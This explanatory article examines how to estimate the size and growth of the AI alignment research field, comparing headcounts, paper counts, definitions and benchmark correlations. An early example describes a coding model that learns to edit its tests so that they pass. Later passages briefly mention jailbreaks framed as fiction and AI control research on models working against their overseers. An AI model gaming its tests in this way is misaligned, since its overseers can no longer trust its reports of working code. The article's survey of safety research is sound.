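# Estimating the size and growth of the alignment research field

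## What is counted, in which units, and why

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety research, which also includes misuse, robustness, tests for dangerous abilities and, in some definitions, fairness and reliability. Nobody keeps a register of the people who do either, so the alignment field's size, growth rate and share of AI research can only be estimated. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

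One headcount found about 600 people in technical AI safety research in 2025. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide, reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or 7,500 a year. To have written them all, the 600 would have had to average an implausible twelve or more each per year. Both figures can still be roughly right, because they count different things. The headcount covers full-time posts at organisations with a safety programme. The article count covers anything, by anyone, that a machine-learning classifier placed near the topic, so an academic who once wrote a paper on fooling image recognition adds to the article count but not to the headcount.

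### The work and the people

Suppose a company trains a model to write software, rewarding it whenever the program passes its tests, and the model learns to edit the tests. A researcher who looks for ways to catch this, or for a training method that gets the model to fix the program instead, does alignment research. Now suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison and presents the request as a scene from a novel. A researcher who builds a filter against such requests does AI safety research in the wider sense, because the harm starts with the user's intentions.

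Job adverts are a more official source. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보) reports in *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* (2026) that OpenAI wants alignment researchers to design experiments that test whether a model follows human intent, and to find ways for people to understand and oversee its judgements. A sample project in Anthropic's advert is to train a model to defeat safety techniques and then measure how well the existing defences hold up.

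Both companies, like Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. Universities, non-profits and government institutes employ the rest of the field. Many of these people spend only part of their week on safety, so careful headcounts are given in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so a professor who spends one day in five on alignment counts as 0.2 FTE.

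### Four units

A headcount measures one input to research, people. It is easy to understand and gives a fair idea of capacity, but it depends heavily on who is counted. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe in December 2022. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* explains that this figure leaves out people still training for such a role, and engineers whose systems might help safety research but have another main purpose. It also leaves out about 800 people in complementary roles, though the 90% interval for that number runs from 2 to 2,357. Including them would roughly triple the total. A headcount also misses researchers who do safety work without calling it that, and it counts a first-year student the same as the head of a team.

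Papers are a public, dated output, and a computer can sort hundreds of thousands of them, which nobody can do with people. But paper counts miss work that nobody was willing to publish. ETO leaves out non-public research, as well as articles that appeared only in Chinese. Secrecy distorts shares more than totals. If a lab publishes 10 safety papers and 90 others in a year, its safety share is 10%. If it does the same work the next year but withholds half of the others for commercial reasons, the share rises to 18% (10 out of 55), although no researcher has changed jobs.

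Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, is also an input. Unlike a headcount, it indicates whether researchers can run their experiments on large models. It is a poor measure of theoretical work, which may need almost none. Some compute is also hard to classify as alignment or capabilities work, since a single training run can make a model both better behaved and more useful.

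The case for measuring compute gets stronger as AI systems take on more research. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of human researchers working on frontier AI at probably under 10,000. It argues that if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of them, in effect increasing the research workforce more than a hundredfold. If this projection came true, a count of human alignment researchers would miss most of the labour, and the share of its compute that a company spends on alignment problems would be a better measure. Frontier labs already use AI extensively for research code, so a headcount leaves out some labour today.

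Money pays for the other inputs, so a budget combines salaries and chips in one number, but how many researchers a given sum pays for depends on their salaries. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* has a scoring table that treats $10 million a year as equivalent to 100 full-time staff, or $100,000 per person. Anthropic's advert for alignment researchers offers $350,000 to $500,000, according to Segye Ilbo. At those salaries, $10 million pays for between 20 and 28 people, before any spending on compute. Spending on safety can therefore rise considerably just because labs bid up the pay of the same researchers.

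### Size, growth and share

Any unit can be used to measure size (the amount at a given date), growth (the change over a stated period) and share (size divided by some total). People often confuse the three.

If the number of alignment researchers grew from 100 to 200 over five years while the AI research workforce grew from 5,000 to 20,000, the field would double in size but its share of the workforce would halve, from 2% to 1%. The same data could support a report of a boom in alignment research or of a decline. In general, a share is multiplied by the growth factor of the part divided by the growth factor of the whole, here 2 ÷ 4.

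In the real publication data, by contrast, AI safety's share of AI research nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports growth of 121% for all AI research and 315% for AI safety over that period. All AI research therefore grew by a factor of 2.21 and AI safety by a factor of 4.15, which means the safety share grew by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 ÷ 2.21). In ETO's update, with data to 2023, the share was still only about 2%. AI safety can therefore fairly be described both as "growing much faster than AI as a whole" and as "a tiny part of AI research".

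A high growth rate often reflects little more than a small starting number. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles with an author at an Indian organisation grew by 1,481%, compared with 66% for American organisations, but the American total is about five times as large (11,829 against 2,327).

A growth rate without a base is even harder to use. Segye Ilbo reports that LinkedIn found a 91% rise in demand for AI safety hires in a year. The category ranges from technical research to policy and product work, and the figure measures vacancies rather than people employed. If a field of 1,000 people advertised 100 jobs last year and 191 this year, and filled them all, this year's hiring would enlarge the field by 19% at most.

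### Why people count

The first reason was an argument about where an extra person does most good. 80,000 Hours breaks the good that one more person does into three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done per fraction of the problem solved) × (fraction solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra person)

The 80,000 Hours guide compares problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as more people join. 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case every doubling of effort produces about the same progress, and the value of one more person is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number already working on the problem. A newcomer adds 1% to a field of 100 people but 0.01% to a field of 10,000, so if returns are logarithmic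 and the other two factors are equal, the newcomer to the smaller field does about a hundred times as much good.

An argument about neglectedness needs only a rough estimate of the field's size. Before 2022, people commonly cited 100 full-time researchers as an order-of-magnitude figure, which was good enough for this purpose. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, so when its estimate rose from 300 people to 400, the score changed by a quarter of a point (2 × log₁₀(400/300) ≈ 0.25). The first estimate took three or four hours of work and the second about two days. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* defends stopping there because the field was highly neglected on either figure and more work would probably not have changed anyone's decision.

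Some of the problems with the argument also affect the counting. A narrow definition makes a field look more neglected, and 80,000 Hours itself warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundary. The scale of the problem and the number of people working on it must at least refer to the same problem. For example, an estimate of all the harm AI might do should not be paired with a count of only the people who study deceptive models.

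Indirect effort is another difficulty. In the guide's example, most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort and lowers the solvability score to compensate. This is consistent, but a headcount quoted on its own leaves out the correction. A low count also doesn't show by itself that a field deserves more people. If other funders are well informed and want the same things, they will already have moved their money to wherever it does the most good, so extra effort in a field they have left alone may achieve little.

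The most important objection for measurement, made in a reply to the estimate of 400, is that counting only those who work "directly" on existential risk leaves out many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people counted. If so, the count depends partly on motive or affiliation, and it can include one researcher while excluding another who writes nearly identical papers.

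Later, people also began counting safety staff to check what companies promise. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) compared the companies' talk of safety with a rough estimate of their staffing, and suggested that everyone working to make the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. By then, promises alone had become weaker evidence. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave its top grade, a C+, to Anthropic and found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments.

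This purpose calls for a different number, the share of one firm's staff who work on safety, tracked over time under a fixed definition. The loss of half a company's safety team moves the 80,000 Hours score by 0.6 points, which a career adviser could almost ignore, but the loss is large for somebody relying on that company's assurances. The size of the field is a poor substitute because the field did not shrink if the people who left OpenAI took safety jobs elsewhere.

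### What an estimate has to specify

To be comparable with another, an estimate needs a definition of the work, a unit, a population (whose work, or which documents), a date or period, and, for a share, a denominator. Here are three of the figures above with these parts filled in.

| | Headcount of about 600 | ETO's 45,000 articles | Kokotajlo's "nearly half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Technical AI safety, including interpretability, evaluations and AI security | A very broad one: safety, security and related concerns | Long-term risks of very powerful AI |
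| Unit | FTE | Articles | People |
| Population | Staff of organisations on a hand-made list | Articles with English titles and abstracts in ETO's database | OpenAI staff |
| Date | 2025 | Total for 2018–2023 | Several months up to August 2024 |
| Denominator | None | None for the total; all AI articles for the 2% share | Staff who once did this work |

Researchers must choose how to define the field, and the same data can support several definitions. Semafor noted in 2024 that the Georgetown researchers had deliberately used the broader definition of AI safety, which is not limited to existential risk. Counts that include only alignment research are far lower.

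The years a count covers matter more here than they would in a slow-moving field. ETO's newer tables cover 2019 to 2024. Dividing the number of American articles in them by their 21% share gives a total of about 56,000 articles. That is roughly a quarter more than the earlier total, although the window has moved by only one year. Changes to the database or the classifier could account for some of the increase.

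The denominator causes the most trouble, because "AI researchers" can mean almost anything. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that existing measures of the AI workforce often lump together jobs with very different skill requirements. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. That seems to be at least a tenth of the effort if the denominator is its figure of under 10,000 frontier researchers, but only about 1% if it is the 100,000 or more capabilities researchers that people were quoting in 2022. Neither is a proper share, since many alignment researchers work at universities and non-profits and may not be included in either total.

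## Deciding what counts as alignment work

Estimates of the field's size depend on what counts as alignment work, and in one set of conference papers this choice changes the count sevenfold. Most published figures fit one of three definitions, ranging from narrow to broad.

A strict count includes only alignment research, mainly interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) and the study of deceptive behaviour. A middle count adds preference tuning (training a model on human or AI judgements of its answers), tests for dangerous abilities, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), safeguards such as content filters, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make the system fail). A broad count adds fairness, explainability and the general reliability of AI systems.

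How broadly to define alignment work depends on the question. A donor worried about AI systems pursuing goals of their own needs the strict count. A government that wants to know how many people could examine a new model before its release needs the middle count. The broad count suits someone asking how much AI research deals with harm of any kind.

### Two published definitions

ETO's broad definition covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job in real use with as few harmful side effects as possible. Developers seldom write down what a system is for, so ETO's annotators assume that nobody intends a result that a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under this assumption, a good deal of fairness research qualifies. For example, the makers of a credit-scoring system presumably don't want it to discriminate illegally, so ETO counts a paper on removing racial bias from credit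 scores as safety research, along with a paper on stopping self-driving cars from killing people. ETO also includes research on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, testing in deployment, and user training.

ETO would probably count a paper on making an AI system follow utilitarian values, but not one that argues for utilitarian ethics. It leaves out work on general accuracy and efficiency, most research on privacy, polls of AI researchers, and the use of AI to fight problems that exist without it, such as crime. It also leaves out research agendas, and it is less likely to accept public-policy research or a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. Annotators exclude articles whose subject is unclear.

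A tracker of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three large machine-learning conferences, used a narrower definition in 2026. A language model puts each paper in one of four classes: AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The tracker counts only the first class as safety, whereas ETO would also include many papers from the reliability and fairness classes.

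| Topic | ETO | Conference tracker | Narrowest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Safety | Safety | Strict |
| Interpretability | Safety | Safety | Strict |
| Abstract alignment theory | Often left out | Safety | Strict |
| Preference tuning | Safety | Safety | Middle |
| Adversarial robustness | Safety | Safety | Middle |
| Other explainable AI | Safety | Reliability class | Broad |
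| Fairness | Safety, unless purely theoretical | Fairness class | Broad |

ETO's definition is broad, but it misses some research that the strict definition includes. Theoretical alignment research often consists of defining a problem that nobody has stated clearly before, and ETO tends to leave out such papers. An estimator therefore can't get a strict count just by removing topics from ETO's articles. Privacy is another mismatch, since *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists it as a safety topic.

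### Four tests for inclusion

Every list of topics relies on some test for what to include, even if nobody has written it down. The simplest test is the researcher's aim. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. This test has some appeal because someone who works on a problem out of concern will probably move on to the next hard problem once the current one becomes routine.

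But researchers rarely state their motives in papers, and they can gain by claiming the right ones. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how people label work from safety teams or famous safety researchers as safety research by default, and how grant applicants may present capability work as safety work. The aim test can also leave out useful research. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) excluded work on "disentanglement", which trains models to represent the world more clearly. Toner and Acharya noted that this work helps interpretability but that researchers often pursue it for other reasons.

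A test based on the problem classifies work by its subject, regardless of the researchers' motives. ETO's definition is mostly of this kind, and an annotator can usually apply it from a title and abstract. The weakness of such a test is that almost any fault in an AI system is a failure to do what people want. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong has not done what its developers intended, so on a literal reading, research on arithmetic is alignment research. ETO avoids this by excluding general accuracy work, though it concedes that accuracy is relevant to robustness. Any such rule is a convention, and two careful people can apply it differently.

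Under the profit test, work doesn't count as alignment work if companies would do it anyway to sell their products. This suits a donor who wants to know whether extra money would add anything. The test's main difficulty is that its results change over time, as they did for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference tuning. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training then makes the highly rated kind more likely. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. Most labs now do it routinely. If the profit test excludes today's RLHF papers but includes similar ones from 2017, the count will show alignment work declining just because one of its methods succeeded.

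Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, also thinks somebody would have developed it eventually. The same is true of most useful research, so the profit test needs a time limit, such as two years, although nobody can observe whether a company would have done the work in that time.

A commercial motive also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses or hallucinations, although lawsuits had already shown that some of these risks cost money. The companies may do more of this work than they publish.

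### Safety progress and general capability

The most demanding test is whether work improves safety more than it improves capability. If a developer can raise its score on a safety benchmark just by training a bigger model, a higher score is poor evidence of safety research. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress, and tried to measure how many benchmarks allow it.

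Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 100% when the rankings match, about zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated any correlation under 40% as low.

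| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, judged by AI (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions used in oversight research (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Users' preferences between chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs, English) | 28.5% |
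| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Comparing scores with training compute gave similar results, with a correlation of 79.8% for MT-Bench. This is a good reason not to take a company's rising safety scores as evidence of how much safety research it does.

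A benchmark's correlation with capability across models is much less useful for sorting papers, because it describes the benchmark, and someone estimating the field's size needs to know what a piece of research contributes. GPQA, for example, was designed to be hard enough for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do. What matters in these experiments is how much the oversight method helps people. A more capable model will answer more GPQA questions correctly, but that doesn't make the oversight method capability research.

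Whether calibration research passes the balance test can also depend on which measure of calibration the estimator looks up. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language test, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score contains a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Estimators can't look up a correlation for interpretability in this study, because Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks.

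Later work has strengthened these doubts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answering questions. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. When the score averaged performance on safe and unsafe records, its correlation with MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 71%. When the score was only the fraction of safe records that a model recognised as safe, the correlation fell to 16%. This second correlation had been 85% when the researchers had tested only nine models.

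Even with the 26 models Ren and colleagues had, a measured correlation of 40% has an approximate 95% interval from about zero to nearly 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer resemble each other.

Benchmark scores are also a flawed measure of safety. Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models on R-Judge's headline score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate and ignore how severe the failures are. The balance test is the right one for someone who wants to slow capabilities relative to safety, but nobody has the evidence to apply it to most individual papers.

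### Product safety and dangerous-capability evaluations

Product safety protects the users of a released product and stops people from abusing it, for example through content filters. It prevents real harm, and some of its technical problems also arise in alignment. A neural network whose behaviour is scored by another network may learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, much as a user exploits a weak filter. Capability alone doesn't seem to solve these problems. In tests by Ren and colleagues, more capable models tended to be less resistant to three kinds of jailbreak, with correlations between −28% and −43%.

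On the other hand, much of product safety deals with misuse, and a company that wants paying customers has to do some product safety work anyway. Arb Research's survey leaves out misuse and work close to products. A reasonable compromise is to separate research from operations. A researcher who invents a better filter belongs in the middle count, but an employee who reviews flagged accounts doesn't belong in any count of research. This distinction hardly affects paper counts, but it can change staff counts a lot because one department may employ both.

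Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The best reason to count them as alignment work is that a developer can't choose suitable precautions without knowing what its model can do. But measuring an ability doesn't by itself reduce it, and many of these tests concern what people might do with a model rather than what goals the model has. Arb Research's survey is inconsistent on this point, since it excludes misuse and general capability tests but has an entry for evaluations of weapons knowledge.

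The correlation of −87.5% for biological weapons comes from the scoring, so it is weaker support for inclusion than it looks. The benchmark lowers a model's safety score for each correct answer, so more knowledgeable models do worse. A chemistry exam that gave marks for wrong answers would show the same pattern. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring the malicious tasks that a person and a model can accomplish together. That would make the tests more informative, but they would still be about misuse.

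It is useful to distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. Testing whether a model can write malicious software belongs in the middle count, while testing whether it deceives its supervisors without being asked is alignment research and belongs in the strict count. Some studies cover both. For example, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more on their own or are easier to attack.

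### Preference tuning

Preference tuning is the hardest case to classify because it serves both safety and commercial goals. Christiano defends his early work on RLHF as alignment research. He argues that the simplest plausible alignment strategies train a model to produce actions that people rate highly, and that someone had to build this basic version before anyone could see where it fails. More ambitious proposals use the same components. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers still need a way to train on the judge's expensive verdicts.

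He grants that RLHF makes models more useful, but thinks it had little effect on the pace of AI, because other methods could do much of the same job and safety researchers were a small fraction of the people advancing the technology. His "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years.

Christiano's main critic in the comments disagreed with him about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had recently released. The critic argued that RLHF was approximately the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that it had removed a barrier to commercial use. He estimated the effect of ChatGPT at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that supervised training on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

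Part of the dispute was about what total to compare the $10 billion with. The critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made it an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was probably willing to accept that. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought forward very advanced AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

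The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as a test of what happens without RLHF, and thought its behaviour made it commercially unviable. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was another commenter's guess. Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

Who was right about the weeks barely affects the count. The early work passes the tests of aim and problem, because Christiano's motive was safety and the problem was getting a model to do what people want. Routine preference tuning today fails the profit test. It also seems to fail the balance test, since MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores both correlate with capability, but those correlations compare different models and don't show what tuning adds to any one of them.

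Christiano himself rejects the idea that all progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and his criteria help divide the topic. He favours work on tasks where human judges can't easily tell whether an answer is right, and on clear cases where a model's output leaves out information the model appears to have. Such work belongs in the strict count even if it uses RLHF. Tuning a chatbot so that customers like its answers better belongs in the middle count. If an estimator can't separate the two, it is best to list preference tuning on its own line. *The Guardrail*, a website that sorts new safety papers, has separate categories for RLHF and alignment theory, so users can add or remove either.

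This decision may affect headcounts more than any other. Arb Research puts the staff who adjust models after their initial training, mostly in companies' post-training teams, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". If few of them are already in the earlier headcount of about 600, adding them would nearly double it. Arb Research's figure is a rough guess, since it spent only about two hours on each entry in its survey and a commenter found made-up paper titles in another entry.

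### Interpretability and monitoring

The strict count includes interpretability because a model's answers may not reveal what it is doing. If researchers could read a model's knowledge or goals from its internal workings, they could catch deception that looks harmless from the outside. Arb Research lists projects that try to detect lies this way.

Plenty of interpretability research has purposes other than alignment. A method that shows a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis may be valuable but have nothing to do with misaligned goals, and developers also want to understand their models so that they can fix them. ETO counts all explainability research, while the tracker puts interpretability under safety and explainable AI under reliability. Toner and Acharya found that deciding what was relevant took far more judgement for interpretability than for robustness. They excluded a group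 of papers on language models that mixed studies of how the models represent language with general work on building and testing them.

Monitoring running systems raises a similar question. Detecting misaligned behaviour is part of alignment research by definition. Researchers in AI control go further, assuming that a model may be working against its overseers and studying how the overseers can still get useful work from it and prevent sabotage. But companies monitor all sorts of software, and Strauss and colleagues describe monitoring language models as an essential part of ordinary quality assurance. They also argue that outside researchers can do little of it because the companies hold the data. Papers will therefore understate how much monitoring goes on, while a company's own figures may make routine operations look like research.

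Monitoring work is better classified by what the monitor looks for than by the word "monitoring". Research on catching a model that hides its actions from its overseers goes in the strict count, research on catching users who abuse the model goes in the middle count, and methods for spotting ordinary errors go in the broad count. Running any of these systems day to day is operations rather than research, however important it is. Separating the two matters most for compute, since a monitor that checks every answer uses compute for as long as the product is in service.

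### How far each decision moves the total

The conference tracker divides its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, so we can see how much these choices matter. The full set is close to a middle count. Most of the papers that a strict count would exclude are about alignment training (457 papers), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and dangerous-capability evaluations (55). Another 39 papers cover governance, strategy, biological risk and AI welfare, which are not technical alignment research either.

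| Papers included | Papers left | Share of all 55,794 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All safety topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without the five topics that belong to the middle count | 1,033 | 1.9% |
| Also without governance, strategy, biological risk and AI welfare | 994 | 1.8% |
| Also without interpretability | 337 | 0.6% |

The strict count is therefore about 994 papers, two thirds of them on interpretability. The other 337 include 164 on scalable oversight, 53 on monitoring and 34 on scheming and deception. Someone who thinks most interpretability research does little for alignment will estimate the field to be about a third as large as someone who disagrees would, even if they agree on everything else.

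Other disputes over what to include make less difference to the count. Leaving out dangerous-capability evaluations lowers the full total by only 2%, compared with 28% for interpretability and 20% for alignment training. These percentages are for conference papers and may be quite different for staff, because a company can employ a large evaluation team that publishes little at conferences.

"Alignment training" is also a looser label than "preference tuning". It may include, for example, methods that train a model to follow written principles, or studies of how training goes wrong. Some of these belong in the strict count, so removing all 457 papers probably removes too many. The strict count would rise from 994 to about 1,220 if half of them belonged in it, and to 1,451 if all of them did.

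An estimator could narrow the present gap of 457 papers by reading a random sample of 50, which might take a day. If they judged 25 of the 50 to be strict alignment research, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, or a little over 60 papers either way.

The definition of alignment work affects estimates of the field's growth as well as its size. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. A count that excludes robustness starts from a lower base and will probably show faster growth. A growth rate therefore needs the same definition at the start and end of the period.

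### Reporting a range and the agreement behind it

Publishing the results under several definitions is better than defending one. For the conference papers, an estimator could give a strict count of 994 to 1,451, depending on whether alignment training is included. The estimator could also give the count without interpretability, 337, and an approximate middle count of 2,328. Readers can then choose the number that fits their question. The list of topics should come with the figures, since two estimators can mean different things by "strict".

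Giving a range of estimates based on different definitions still assumes that people can apply each definition consistently. To check this, two people should independently classify the same random sample, and the report should state how often they agreed. Toner and Acharya read random samples to estimate what share of each group of papers was relevant, and gave a margin of 10% either way. A margin for sampling error does not account for disagreement between readers about which papers are relevant.

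Simple agreement can be misleading when the category is rare. Suppose two people read 200 papers and each marks 20 as alignment research, but only 10 papers are on both lists. They agree on those 10 and on the 170 that neither marked, which makes 90%. Yet if each had marked 10% of the papers at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

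kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Cohen's kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The count is 10 papers if both readers must agree and 30 if either one is enough. When the gap is that wide, the two readers should review the papers they disagreed on, rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement, and test it on a fresh sample before anyone counts the rest.

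## Counting the researchers

Most people who estimate the field's headcount start with organisations, which are easier to find than individual researchers, and guess how many people at each one work in the field. Stephen McAleese has done this twice, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). The headcount of about 600 comes from the second. Both counts cover AI safety rather than alignment alone.

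### From organisations to a total

McAleese starts with a list of organisations. For the 2025 count, he used web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and got further data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He estimates each organisation's FTEs from its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its research output, and describes the result as an intuitive guess. He then adds up the FTEs of the organisations that are still active. To trace the field's growth, he combines the staff numbers with the organisations' founding years to get a total for each year since 2010, and fits a curve to those totals.

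| | 2022 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical organisations | 21, plus a row for "other" people | 67 active |
| Technical FTEs | 277, rounded to 300 | 604, rounded to 600 |
| Non-technical organisations | 12, plus an "other" row | 49 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 86, rounded to 100 | about 500 |

The non-technical rows cover policy, governance and advocacy, so an estimate of the alignment research field should exclude them. People often quote the combined totals of 400 and 1,100 without mentioning that nearly half of the 1,100 are non-technical.

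In 2022 McAleese also gave a low and a high guess for each organisation. He added up the low guesses and the high guesses separately to get a range of 99 to 558 technical FTEs. This range is right if the guesses all err in the same direction, for example because he was too strict about what counts as safety work. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out and the range would be about 200 to 375. The 2025 table gives a single number for each organisation, although its guesses are no more certain.

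### Mistakes and guesses in the table

The 2025 article contains three totals for technical FTEs: 604, 629 and 645. The 629 includes 25 FTEs at organisations that have closed or stopped technical work, and the 604 excludes them. The table's rows add up to 629, so the 645 at the foot of the table is wrong. It is probably left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. A reader noticed the duplicate, and the organisation now has a single row with 30. In the non-technical table, the rows add up to 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, while the text gives 500 at 49.

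Anyone can find such slips by adding up the rows again, and they change the total by only a few percent. The guesses for individual organisations can be off by much more. McAleese gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, 25 FTEs in 2022 and 10 in 2025, but a researcher there put the 2025 number at 18. The rows for frontier labs may also be too low. Some non-technical rows are too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

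It's also unclear whether everyone in the technical total does research. MATS, Apart Research, PIBBSS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety account for 83 of the 604 FTEs. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) describes all five as field-building organisations, meaning they train, house or connect researchers. Some of their staff and fellows publish research, but an estimator who wants to count only researchers should check these rows first.

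McAleese gives each organisation one category, which makes it hard to get a strict count from his table. He puts all 40 FTEs at Anthropic under interpretability, for example. The categories that clearly belong in a strict count, such as interpretability, AI control and alignment theory, add up to about 150 FTEs. Evaluations and AI security account for another 121, most of which belong in the middle count. But 272 FTEs are in two mixed categories, "LLM safety" and "misc technical AI safety research". Depending on what these people do, the strict count could be about 150 to 420.

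The largest gap is probably in academia. The table lists 16 active university groups or individual academics with about 130 FTEs, and only one group, at Peking University, is clearly Chinese. The same Berkeley researcher argued that the count really measures people at AI safety organisations, and that plenty of academics work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed, and had already written on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that he suspected safety research in universities had grown faster than the new organisations and that the true number could be much higher.

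McAleese counts teams that work on safety full-time, which also leaves out people who spend only part of their time on it. He acknowledges that staff who sometimes do safety work could add significantly to an organisation's effective number of FTEs. The same applies to a university researcher who spends most of the week on ordinary language-model benchmarks and the rest on alignment methods. If 1,000 such people each spent one day in five on safety, they would add 200 FTEs, a third of the published total.

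### How much of the increase is real

Between the two counts the technical total rose by 327 FTEs. Matching the organisations in the two tables shows where the increase came from.

| Source of the change | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations founded in 2023 or later | +238 |
| Organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list | +143 |
| Growth at the 17 organisations on both lists | +56 |
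| Organisations that closed or dropped out | −30 |
| The "other" row of 2022, which has no equivalent in 2025 | −80 |
| Total | +327 |

Founding dates are also sometimes unreliable. The table lists 2023 as the founding date of Alignment of Complex Systems, a Prague group, but the group was already on the 2022 list, so it is among the 17 above.

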